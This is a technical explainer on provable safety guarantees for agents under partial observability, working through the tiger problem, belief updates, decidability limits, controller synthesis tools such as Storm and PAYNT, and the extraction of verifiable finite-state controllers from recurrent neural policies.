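# Combining formal verification and machine learning to guarantee safety when the state is only partly observed

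## What a safety guarantee means when the state is hidden

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly automated, to show that a system has a stated property. Machine learning trains a component, such as the neural network that steers a robot, on data or by trial and error, but training alone does not prove how the component will behave in a new situation. Researchers in planning, robotics and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) combine the two, hoping to get capable behaviour with proven properties.

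Proving that an agent is safe is hard even when it sees everything relevant about its surroundings, and most robots do not. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that finds its way through an office building with sensors that sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot may be nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but have no way to tell which. A proof that a left turn is safe on the fourth floor is then not enough, because the robot may be on the seventh. This situation, in which the agent's observations do not determine the true state, is called partial observability. A proof has to cover every state the agent might be in, given everything it has observed, and the record of observations grows with each step. Learning can help an agent cope with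 this growth, but it is an open question whether a safety guarantee still holds when learning is used, and how strong that guarantee can be.

### States, histories and beliefs

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has sets of states, actions and observations. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and an observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability that the agent then observes o. Kaelbling and colleagues add a reward for each state and action. Work on safety adds a set of bad states. Definitions differ slightly. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives each state one fixed observation, while *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) attaches signals to transitions and notes that either form can be converted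 into the other, though the state space may grow somewhat.

The agent never receives the state s. It has only a history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action from that history. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 observation sequences after ten steps and over a million after twenty, so writing a policy as a table that lists an action for every history quickly becomes impractical.

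The usual remedy is to keep a belief, the probability distribution over states given the whole history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, the factor O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells with a wall at each end. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. A robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal after one attempt, its belief is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells one, two and four. After a second attempt without seeing the goal, its belief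 is 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that no further detail of the history would improve the agent's estimate of the state or its choice of action. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observed decision process whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, even over two states.

A coarser summary keeps only the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) updates the support using only the graph of possible transitions, without their probabilities. There are finitely many supports, but a support doesn't record how likely each state is. In the corridor, the support is still cells one, two and four after both moves, although by then the belief gives cell four a high probability.

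### Two doors

Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a smaller problem that has most of the difficulties. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen. Each time it listens, it hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. In the original, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) uses a one-shot version as a test problem. This version ends when the agent opens a door, and it is more convenient for discussing safety because it has separate end states for a dead and a living agent.

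The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 for each door. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the observation factor matters. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and after a second growl from the left it is

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.9698.

A growl from the right would now cancel one from the left and bring the belief back to 0.85. The belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other, and with a lead of k growls it is 1 / (1 + (3/17)ᵏ). Larger problems rarely allow an exact sum over states, so a particle filter approximates the belief with a set of weighted sample states. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows a particle filter giving about 0.85 after the first growl.

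Only the lead matters, so the agent doesn't need to compute beliefs while it runs. Kaelbling and colleagues found the best policy for the resetting game, with a reward of 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger and −1 for each listen, and compressed it into a small graph. The agent listens until one side leads by two growls, then opens the opposite door. This graph is a finite-state controller, a policy with finitely many memory nodes that selects an action and a next node based on the current node and observation. Three nodes are enough here, one each for a lead of one growl on the left, no lead, and a lead of one on the right.

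Fixing the controller removes every choice from the problem, and what remains is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with known probabilities. Model checking, the algorithmic computation of whether or how probably a model satisfies a property, then comes down to linear equations. Suppose the tiger is on the left. Let x₀ be the probability of eventually opening the safe door from the node with no lead, x₊ from a correct lead of one, and x₋ from a mistaken lead of one. Then

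x₀ = 0.85 x₊ + 0.15 x₋,  x₊ = 0.85 + 0.15 x₀,  x₋ = 0.85 x₀,

which gives x₀ = 0.7225 / 0.745, again 0.9698. By symmetry the answer is the same with the tiger on the right. Nothing in the calculation depends on where the controller came from. A person could have written it, or a program could have extracted it from a neural network.

Waiting for a longer lead buys more safety and costs more listening:

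| Lead before opening | Probability of the safe door | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9698 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 5.7 |

Less reliable listening also requires more memory. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the optimal controller needed a lead of five, which gives a belief of about 0.957, compared with 0.775 for a lead of two. They also point out that no known formula bounds the size of the optimal controller by the size of the problem, so a tiny model can need a lot of memory.

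### Why safety needs a goal

A safety property requires that the agent never enter a bad state. In the two-door problem, an agent can satisfy this trivially by listening forever, since it avoids the tiger with probability one if it never opens a door. A robot can likewise satisfy a safety property by staying on its charger.

For this reason, much of the work uses a reach-avoid property, which requires the agent to reach a goal without first entering a bad state. Here the goal is to open the safe door, so an agent that listens forever fails. Carr and colleagues block every action that could lead out of the region where success is still possible, but they note that blocking actions cannot force the agent to reach the goal. They also need to assume fairness, meaning that if the agent visits a state infinitely often, it tries every permitted action there infinitely often.

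Penalising the agent for listening, as in the original game, also pushes it to act, but the rewards then set the acceptable risk implicitly. Opening at a belief of 0.85 has an expected reward of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, and opening at 0.9698 has one of about 6.7. The reward-maximising agent therefore accepts a three per cent chance of the tiger because someone chose rewards of 10 and −100. A penalty of −10,000 would make it listen longer. A specification with an explicit probability states the acceptable risk directly.

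Some dangers appear only over a sequence of states. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit, although no single moment looks wrong, and it labels whole or partial trajectories, rather than states, as safe or unsafe. The alternative is to add a running record of the speed to the state, which keeps the property simple but makes the model bigger.

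### Probability one, a threshold, a deadline

The strictest of the common probabilistic guarantees is the almost-sure guarantee, which requires the property to hold with probability one. Carr and colleagues call a policy winning for a reach-avoid property if it enters bad states with probability zero and reaches the goal with probability one. The two-door problem has no winning policy. Any finite series of growls has some chance of occurring with the tiger behind either door, so the agent takes a risk whenever it opens one. The belief support therefore contains both tiger positions at the start and after every possible series of growls, and for these properties the support alone determines whether a winning policy exists.

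But a longer lead always lowers the risk, which can be made as small as one likes. Belly and colleagues distinguish two cases. A property has value 1 if policies can bring its probability arbitrarily close to one, and it holds almost surely only if a single policy achieves probability one. The two-door problem has value 1, but no policy achieves probability one.

They also show that a small change to the problem lets the agent open the correct door with probability one. In their variant, listening occasionally produces a signal that can occur only when the tiger is on a particular side. The agent listens until it gets that signal, which shrinks the support to one state, and then opens the door. However, there is no limit on how long this may take. If each listen had a one per cent chance of producing the signal, the agent would need 100 listens on average, and in 37 per cent of runs it would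 still be waiting after the hundredth.

A threshold guarantee requires the property to hold with at least, or more than, a stated probability. It is useful when certainty is impossible or takes too long to reach. A lead of two is enough for a threshold of 0.95, but the agent needs a lead of three for 0.99. For pure safety, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy keeps the agent safe with probability above α, some finite-state controller does too. One can therefore limit the search to controllers with finite memory without losing anything in principle.

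A finite-horizon guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, and for reach-avoid properties it can be harder to meet than a guarantee with no deadline. Suppose the agent must open a door after at most two listens. Its best chance of choosing the safe door is 0.85, the same as after one listen, because the two growls disagree in 25.5 per cent of runs and the agent then has to guess. Three listens raise the chance to 0.939 and five raise it to 0.973, so with a deadline the agent must be allowed five listens to reach the threshold of 0.95. The controller that waits for a lead of two exceeds 0.95 after 2.7 listens on average, but a run can continue for as long as the growls keep alternating.

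For pure safety a finite horizon works the other way and makes the demand easier, because danger after the last step does not count.

### One step or the whole run

Even if an agent is safe with probability at least 0.99 at each time t, the probability that it stays safe for the whole run can still be lower than 0.99. A guarantee for the whole run has to state that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent is safe at every time t.

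Suppose an agent runs for 50 steps and, if it has been safe so far, stays safe at each step with probability at least 0.99, whatever has happened before. The whole run is then safe with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. If 0.99 is instead the probability of being safe at each step considered alone, without conditioning on earlier steps, we can't multiply the probabilities. We can only add the 50 failure probabilities, which total at most 0.5, so the run is safe with probability at least 0.5. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole run by multiplying, the agent needs a conditional probability of about 0.9998 at each step.

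In the original tiger game, an agent that opens each door with a belief of 0.9698 that it is safe has less than a 50% chance of avoiding the tiger across 23 doors.

Robotics research has been moving from guarantees at single points in time to guarantees over a whole run. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, observe that earlier safety filters over beliefs (components that override an action judged unsafe) gave only the first kind. Their own bound covers a finite run. With M measurements and a failure level of δ for each, the run stays safe with probability above (1 − δ)ᴹ, under an assumption about how the belief changes when a measurement arrives. This is the same product as above. It also appears in Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, for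 systems whose state is fully visible, so hidden state is not what causes the bound to fall as the run gets longer. Keeping the bound at 0.99 over many measurements requires shrinking δ roughly in proportion to 1/M.

*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) avoids the product by using bounds on the error between the estimated and the true state that hold at all the sampled times simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α. The bounds come from conformal prediction, which derives them from held-out data. If the controller keeps the estimate far enough from every obstacle to absorb the error, the true state stays safe over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − α. The horizon no longer appears as an exponent, but an error bound that covers all the times at once is generally wider than a bound for one time, so the controller has to take a larger detour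 around obstacles.

Limiting the risk of each action separately does not guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run either. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a popular rule of this kind, again for visible states. With a limit of 0.1, the rule can allow two successive actions that together push the probability of a bad state above 0.1. Whether the later action is acceptable depends on how much risk the agent has already taken, so the safeguard needs its own memory.

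Over an infinite run, any constant risk per step eventually reduces the probability of staying safe to zero, so a positive threshold is possible only because the risk can stop. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that every run that stays safe forever, except for a set of runs with probability zero, reaches a belief from which a policy can keep the agent safe with probability one. Their example is a robot on a grid that sees only the colour of its cell. It tries three moves to the right, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it was. If all three succeed, it can move back and forth between two safe cells forever with no further risk, so the controller is safe forever with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

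### Confidence in the data

So far the probabilities have described the growls, the moves and the noise in the world. Learning part of the model from data adds another kind of uncertainty, because the sample might be unrepresentative. Wu and colleagues separate the two kinds. They know how the system moves, but they have only a finite sample of the disturbances that affect it and don't know their distribution. They show that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the sample, if the certification procedure accepts, the system stays in the safe set for the given number of steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε bounds the probability that a run leaves the safe set within those steps, while δ bounds how often, if the data collection were repeated, the procedure would accept even though that probability was greater than ε.

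In the two-door example, suppose nobody knows that listening is 85 per cent reliable, and an engineer records 1,000 independent growls with the tiger's position known, of which 850 are correct. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, puts the true reliability above 0.811 with 95 per cent confidence. At 0.811, the controller that waits for a lead of two finds the safe door with probability 0.949. This is just below a threshold of 0.95, which the controller met when the reliability was given. With 10,000 growls and the same proportion correct, the guaranteed figure rises to 0.964. More data at that proportion would bring it closer to 0.9698 but not above it, because the remaining three per cent of failures come from incorrect growls, which more data can't prevent.

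Starting points can also be sampled. A designer who cannot prove that a controller works from every initial state or belief may test it on a random selection. If 299 independently drawn starting points all pass an exact check, then with 95 per cent confidence at most one per cent of starting points, weighted by their probability of being drawn, would fail it. Those failures may all lie in one region, and a robot that always starts there will fail every time. Wu and colleagues avoid this gap because their guarantee applies to each starting state, although the confidence of 1 − δ holds for each state separately, not for all of them at once.

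### What the guarantee rests on

All these guarantees are conditional. As Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system." A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe under its stated assumptions, but soundness does not guarantee that those assumptions are true.

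The belief update depends heavily on them. The figure of 0.9698 is calculated on the assumption that the two growls err independently. If the second is an echo of the first, the agent still computes 0.9698 and opens the door, but it is right with probability 0.85. Its arithmetic is correct, yet it meets the tiger about five times as often as the calculation implies.

Almost-sure guarantees are strict, but they can require less knowledge of the model. Carr and colleagues need only the graph of the POMDP, meaning which transitions are possible. For pure avoidance, the graph may even include transitions that do not exist in reality. These may restrict the agent more than necessary, but they do not make it less safe. A missing transition can undermine the guarantee, because the agent may reach a state that its belief support does not contain. Methods that work from data replace the known model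 with conditions on the sample. Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known exactly and that disturbances are independent and come from one fixed distribution. A robot that moves from a dry floor to a wet one violates the assumption of a fixed distribution, even if its software has not changed.

Under such assumptions, learning can contribute a policy for a problem too large to solve exactly, a perception model that estimates the state from camera images, or a safe set (a region of states or beliefs from which the agent can stay safe). It can also help the agent gather information, which safety under partial observability often depends on. Vahs and colleagues use reinforcement learning to learn a function over beliefs that guides a robot towards less uncertainty, and their controllers run in real time on beliefs with more than 10,000 dimensions.

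Good average performance does not prove that a learned policy is safe. Belly and colleagues tested three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms on the two-door variant with certain signals, giving them the current belief support as input. They could not get the algorithms to match the exact policy with moderate tuning. The reported training run lasted only 10,000 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the algorithms could achieve with more effort. But even a perfect score in 500 simulated games would not guarantee that a network would act safely in the next one.

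Verification can check a finished component, producing either a proof or a counterexample, which is a set of runs that shows why the property fails. It can also restrict the agent's actions at runtime. If the model behind the restriction is right, the quality of the learned policy then affects only performance, not safety. For a finite-state controller, the check is easier to obtain than the restriction. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the computation the check requires grows only polynomially with the sizes of the POMDP and the controller, whereas whether any controller meets a given safety threshold is undecidable in general.

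## Why exact verification stops scaling, and what remains cheap to check

An exact search for a safe policy has to account for every belief, plan or controller that could matter. Under partial observability, these sets grow very quickly or are infinite. The difficulty of the search depends on which guarantee the agent has to meet.

### How hard each guarantee is to find

Almost-sure guarantees depend only on the belief support, and a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. In principle, an algorithm can list them all and determine which ones allow a winning policy. With 20 states there are up to 1,048,575 supports, and with 300 states there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many models reach only a few of them. The two-door problem, for example, stays in a single support until the agent opens a door. But deciding whether a winning policy exists for a reach-avoid property is EXPTIME-complete,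 so every correct algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues note that even for pure safety, the policy may also need exponentially many memory nodes.

Threshold guarantees depend on the exact belief, but a deadline keeps the problem finite. There are only finitely many plans for a fixed number of steps, and each plan has a vector α that lists its probability of success from every state. The best achievable probability at a belief b is then

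V(b) = max over α of Σₛ α(s) b(s).

In the two-door problem with no listens left, opening the right door succeeds with probability 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, and opening the left door has the opposite vector. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, V(b) is the larger of b and 1 − b.

Exact verification stops scaling because the number of vectors grows rapidly with the length of the plan. A longer plan consists of a first action and a follow-up plan for each possible observation. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) therefore gives the number of vectors to compute for one more step as |U| · |Γ|^|Y|, where |U| is the number of actions, |Y| the number of observations and |Γ| the number of vectors for the remaining steps. With three actions and two possible growls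 as observations, one initial vector becomes 3, then 27, then 2,187, then 14,348,907 after four steps. An exact method can discard vectors that are never the best choice, but far too many may still remain. For horizons no longer than the number of states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

Lesser and Oishi avoid the explosion by keeping only one vector for each belief in a finite sample. Dropping vectors can only lower the maximum, so the result is still a lower bound on the safety probability. But a small sample may make the bound too low to be useful.

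Fixing the size of the controller in advance limits the policy's memory, but the problem is still NP-hard when the policy may randomise its choices, as Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs*.

The threshold problem is undecidable when there is neither a deadline nor a memory limit, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every POMDP and every threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this for plans that must succeed with more than a given probability and for policies that must avoid certain states. They adapted a result about probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. A POMDP whose observations tell the agent nothing works in much the same way, because a policy is then just a string of actions,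 and the question is whether any string, however long, raises the probability of success above the threshold. The automaton problem is undecidable even for a fixed automaton with seven states and five symbols, where only the starting distribution varies.

Even a rough estimate of the highest probability of reaching a goal cannot always be computed. Even if we know that either some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every policy succeeds with probability at most 0.01, no algorithm can determine in every case which is true.

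### Exploring beliefs and searching controllers

Practical tools therefore search for good controllers without guaranteeing that they will find one whenever one exists. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, starts from the initial belief and computes the possible successor beliefs for each action and observation, up to some limit. For beliefs just beyond the limit, it uses the value of a simple policy that the agent could follow from there. The result is a finite, fully observed decision process, which ordinary model checking can solve.

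*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute the cut-off values from any finite-state controller. Model checking first computes p(s, n), the probability that the controller reaches the goal from state s and memory node n. The cut-off value of a belief b is then the largest value of Σₛ b(s) p(s, n) over all nodes n. Since p(s, n) needs computing only once, each new belief requires little more than a weighted average. The final result is a lower bound that a real controller achieves by following the computed actions inside the explored region and switching to the finite-state controller at its edge.

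The choice of that simple controller, the cut-off policy, affects the computed value. Suppose Storm explores the two-door problem up to a lead of one growl and cuts off at a lead of two. If the cut-off policy listens forever, its value is zero, and the best remaining option is to open a door after one growl, which succeeds with probability 0.85. If the cut-off policy instead opens the door opposite the last growl, the value at the start rises to 0.9698. With the same policy, exploring up to a lead of two and cutting off at three raises it to 0.9945.

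In this problem, each extra growl of lead adds only two new beliefs. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon, and the computation needed to update one belief grows with the square of the number of states. In Storm, the unfolding becomes too large before there is a finite model to solve.

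Safety over an infinite run adds a further difficulty because, unlike a run that has reached its goal, a run that has been safe so far can still fail. If the beliefs never repeat, every safe run eventually leaves the explored region, and the guarantee then depends entirely on the cut-off policy. Chakraborty and colleagues found that Storm could explore millions of beliefs on small grids and still return a safety bound of zero.

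PAYNT, a tool for synthesising probabilistic programs, searches over controllers instead, so it never has to enumerate beliefs. It tries controllers with one node, then two, and so on. In the simplest form, a controller with k nodes must specify an action and a next node for every combination of node and observation. With |A| actions and |Z| observations, this gives (k|A|)^(k|Z|) candidates. The two-door problem has three actions and, counting the silence before the first growl, three observations that matter. This gives 27 candidates with one node, 46,656 with two and about 387 million with three. The controller that waits for a lead of two has three nodes.

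PAYNT checks these controllers in families rather than one at a time. For each family, it builds a decision process that can follow a different member at each step. This process has more freedom than any single controller, so its best and worst values bound the values of the whole family. If the best value is no better than that of a controller already found, PAYNT discards the family. Otherwise it splits the family and tries again.

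The extra freedom can make the bounds too loose to exclude anything. In the two-door problem, the decision process can follow one controller that opens the right door when the tiger is on the left, and a different controller when the tiger is on the right. Its upper bound is therefore 1, although no single controller can succeed with certainty. PAYNT has to fix more choices before the bound becomes useful, and every additional memory node adds choices to fix. The search grows too large as PAYNT splits the families.

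Andriushchenko and colleagues give two small examples that show how PAYNT and Storm differ. In the first, repeating the same action reaches the goal in four steps on average, and PAYNT finds this controller in less than a second. But the problem has infinitely many reachable beliefs, and after exploring 1,000 of them, Storm produces a controller that takes about 4.1 steps. The second example has only nine reachable beliefs and is trivial for Storm. But the best controller needs three nodes, so PAYNT has to search a space of about 20 billion candidates. It finds the best one after 105 model-checking queries and uses another 440 to prove that no three-node controller is better.

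SAYNT combines the two methods in a loop. By default, PAYNT searches for 60 seconds and passes its best controller to Storm, which uses it for cut-off values during 10 seconds of belief exploration. In its next search, PAYNT first considers only the actions that Storm's policy uses under each observation, and adds memory where that policy takes several actions under the same observation. Restricting the actions might exclude the best controller, so PAYNT searches the full set afterwards.

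In the example with nine beliefs, guidance from Storm's policy cuts the number of queries by a factor of ten. Andriushchenko and colleagues built a larger problem that neither tool solves optimally on its own. Within 15 minutes, Storm finds a controller that takes 18,870 steps on average and PAYNT finds one that takes 8,223. Giving PAYNT's controller to Storm reduces the average to 6,471 steps, and the full loop reaches the optimum of 4,805.

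SAYNT can delay the growth of both searches but not prevent it. Its belief-based controllers have a node for every explored belief, and larger cut-off controllers take longer to analyse. If SAYNT runs out of time, model checking has still established the value of the best controller found so far, though the user may not know whether a better one exists.

### Checking a controller once it exists

Checking a given controller is much easier, because fixing the controller leaves only a Markov chain, as in the two-door problem. Suppose the world is in state s and the controller is in node n. The node and the observation in s determine the action a and the next node n′. The world then moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), so the pair (s, n) moves to (s′, n′) with that same known probability. These pairs are the states of the chain, so it has at most |S| · |N| states, where |S| is the number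 of POMDP states and |N| is the number of controller nodes. If the controller randomises, Hudák and colleagues average over its possible actions and next nodes, which still gives a Markov chain.

For a reach-avoid property, let x(s, n) be the probability of reaching the goal safely from a pair. It is 1 at the goal and 0 at a bad state or wherever the goal is unreachable, which a graph search can determine. For every other pair,

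x(s, n) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) x(s′, n′).

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair, and standard elimination solves it in a number of arithmetic operations that grows at most as the cube of the number of pairs. For pure safety, the same calculation gives the probability of reaching a bad state, and the probability of staying safe is 1 minus that.

The controller that waits for a lead of two has three nodes, and the tiger has two possible positions, so the product has six pairs and two end states. Symmetry reduces the calculation to the three equations that gave 0.9698 earlier.

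A controller that opens a door after one growl succeeds with probability 0.85, below the required 0.95. The counterexample for a known tiger position is a single run in which the first growl is misleading and the agent opens the wrong door. This run has probability 0.15, three times the permitted failure probability.

The agent has to act without knowing where the tiger is, but the model checker can track the tiger's true position alongside the controller's memory, so this calculation doesn't use beliefs. A POMDP with 10,000 states and a controller with 100 nodes give at most a million state-node pairs, whereas the bound on the number of belief supports for the same POMDP has more than 3,000 digits.

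"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the model written out state by state. A model described by 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states, and its product with even a small controller is then also large. Exact verification also requires the controller to have finite memory. A recurrent neural network carries a vector of real numbers from one step to the next, so its product with the model isn't finite. Hudák and colleagues note that the value of such a controller is generally intractable to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it by simulation.

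### Finite memory, but no limit on how much

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if a policy is safe with probability strictly above a threshold α, then some finite-memory policy is too. They construct it by following the original policy for a finite number of steps, then switching to a policy that keeps the agent safe almost surely. A controller can store the finitely many histories up to the switch, and the second policy needs only finite memory. Because the original policy's probability of safety is strictly above α, the new policy's can be slightly lower and still exceed α.

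Their published proof relies on the claim, mentioned earlier, that almost every run that stays safe forever reaches a belief from which safety is certain. This claim is too strong. Suppose an agent must open one of two valves at every step. One valve is faulty, equally likely to be the left or the right, and it bursts with probability 0.5 at each use. An agent that always uses the left valve stays safe forever with probability 0.5. After ten uses without a burst, the probability that the left valve is faulty has fallen to 1 in 1,025, but it never reaches zero, so the agent never reaches a belief from which safety is certain.

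The theorem still holds, because the switch doesn't have to be perfectly safe. Along almost every run that stays safe forever, the original policy's probability of remaining safe approaches one. Once that probability is high enough, the construction can ignore states that are very unlikely under the current belief. From each remaining state, the original policy fails only with a tiny probability. In a finite POMDP, if no policy could keep the agent safe almost surely from all those states, every policy would fail from at least one of them with some fixed minimum probability. So once the original policy's failure probability from each remaining state is below that minimum, some policy must be almost surely safe from all of them. Switching to that policy fails with at most the small total probability of the ignored states. In the valve example, the resulting controller keeps using the left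 valve.

The argument does not apply when the requirement is "at least α" and the best possible probability is exactly α, because any lower probability would violate the requirement.

The theorem also does not make the search decidable. A computer can list controllers in order of size, check each one and stop at the first that exceeds the threshold, but if none does, the search runs forever. The theorem gives no computable bound on how large a controller might have to be. With such a bound, the computer could check every controller up to that size and answer no if none exceeded the threshold, which would contradict the result of Madani and colleagues. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) also notes that the undecidability results for probabilistic automata carry over to POMDPs with finite-memory controllers.

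For pure safety, a second search can sometimes show that the answer is no. It computes the best probability of staying safe for one step, then two, then three. These probabilities fall towards the best probability for an infinite run, so if that limit is below α, one of them will eventually drop below α. Neither search stops if the best probability is exactly α, and this case makes the problem undecidable. The second search doesn't work for reaching a goal. The probability of reaching it within a deadline rises as the deadline gets longer, so a low value may only mean that the deadline was too short.

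## Neural policies turned into finite-state controllers

Finding a good controller is hard, but checking one takes little computation. A designer can therefore search with a method that offers no guarantees, such as reinforcement learning with a recurrent neural network, and then check only the result. The network keeps a vector h of real numbers, its hidden state, and updates it after every observation z with a learned function, h′ = η(h, z). Another learned function maps h to a probability for each action. Training adjusts both functions together, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance what the agent should remember or how many memory nodes it needs. Similar histories tend to produce similar hidden states, which means the network can produce sensible actions after histories that never came up in training. Training uses simulated runs and doesn't require enumerating beliefs or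 controllers.

### Verifying the network directly

The hidden state also makes the network hard to verify, because the product of the network and the model can have infinitely many states even when the network behaves simply. Suppose a network trained on the two-door problem stores the lead in a single number, adding roughly 1 for a growl from the left and subtracting roughly 1 for one from the right. After one growl from each side the number might be 0.03 instead of 0, and after another pair 0.05. The network may still act exactly like the three-node controller, even though its memory never returns to an earlier value.

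No algorithm can decide in every case whether a system controlled by a neural network ever reaches a target set. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that the question is undecidable for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, even with integer weights, a single starting point and a trivial system to control. Networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough for this result. When the system is trivial, the network in effect processes its own output repeatedly, much as a recurrent network does with its hidden state. A related result in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) is that networks only four neurons wide are Turing complete when iterated, meaning that they can carry out any computation.

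The problem is more manageable when the number of steps is limited. One can copy the network once per step and feed each copy's memory into the next, which produces a feed-forward network with the same behaviour. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) calls this unrolling and notes that it is sound, but that it adds (t − 1) · n nodes for a network with n memory units and t steps, while the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. For 32 memory units and 600 steps, that is 19,168 extra nodes. The paper instead uses an invariant, a constraint on the memory that holds at the start and that every step preserves. This avoids copying the network for each step, but requires finding an invariant tight enough to exclude the bad outputs.

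Other work verifies networks with memory directly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes with sets of states instead of single runs, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) checks agents against formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for describing properties of whole runs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) criticise existing tools for relying on restrictive assumptions or enclosing the hidden states in sets so coarse that the results are too conservative or inconclusive. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, runs the trained policy to sample the hidden states it can actually produce, then estimates the probability of a violation with a bound on the error and a stated confidence. This scales to teams of agents,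 but the result is a statistical estimate, not an exact value.

Plain simulation gives a similar kind of estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,000 independent runs are enough to estimate the success probability to within about 0.03 with 95 per cent confidence, using the observed success rate.

### Training the network in Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues' framework, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network, constructs a small finite-state controller that imitates it, and uses Storm to compute the controller's exact value. It does not verify the network itself. Carr, Jansen and Topcu had already extracted controllers from recurrent networks and verified them in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020). Lexpop's main additions are deep reinforcement learning and a new extraction method.

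Lexpop requires a POMDP whose states and probabilities are all known. It uses this model to simulate runs and, at the end, to check the controller. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses only observations, actions and rewards, and improves the policy in small steps. PPO calculates the ratio of each sampled action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and its objective gives no further benefit for moving this ratio more than 20 per cent away from 1. The network has a recurrent layer of 32 units between two ordinary layers of 64.

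PPO learns from runs of the current policy, so it constantly needs new runs. Storm can simulate a model, but it was too slow to supply them. Hudák and colleagues therefore use Storm only to read the model description and turn it into sparse arrays of transition probabilities. Compiled code uses these arrays to run 256 simulations in parallel.

The rewards in training differ from the property that Storm later checks. When the task is to reach a target, the agent receives a reward of 40 on arrival and no penalty for failing, because penalties usually made the policies too cautious. PPO also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so reaching the target after 600 steps is worth only about 5 per cent as much as reaching it immediately, although the property has no deadline. These differences can produce a worse policy but not a false guarantee, because Storm evaluates the controller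 on the original property.

### Extraction by merging histories

To extract a controller, Lexpop first records about a million observation-action pairs from the trained network, using 4,001 steps in each of 256 simulations. It treats the network as a black box, using only these records. Hudák and colleagues compare two ways of turning the records into a controller.

The first is Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata. It arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until they differ. In the two-door problem, the tree has separate nodes for the start, for a growl from the left, and for a growl from the left followed by one from the right. Each node represents one history, so the tree is far too large to be a useful controller. Alergia then merges nodes whose recorded futures are similar. After one growl from each side, the network behaves as it did at the start,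 so Alergia can merge those two nodes. With enough data and a network that waits until one side leads by two growls, repeated merging reduces the tree to the familiar three nodes.

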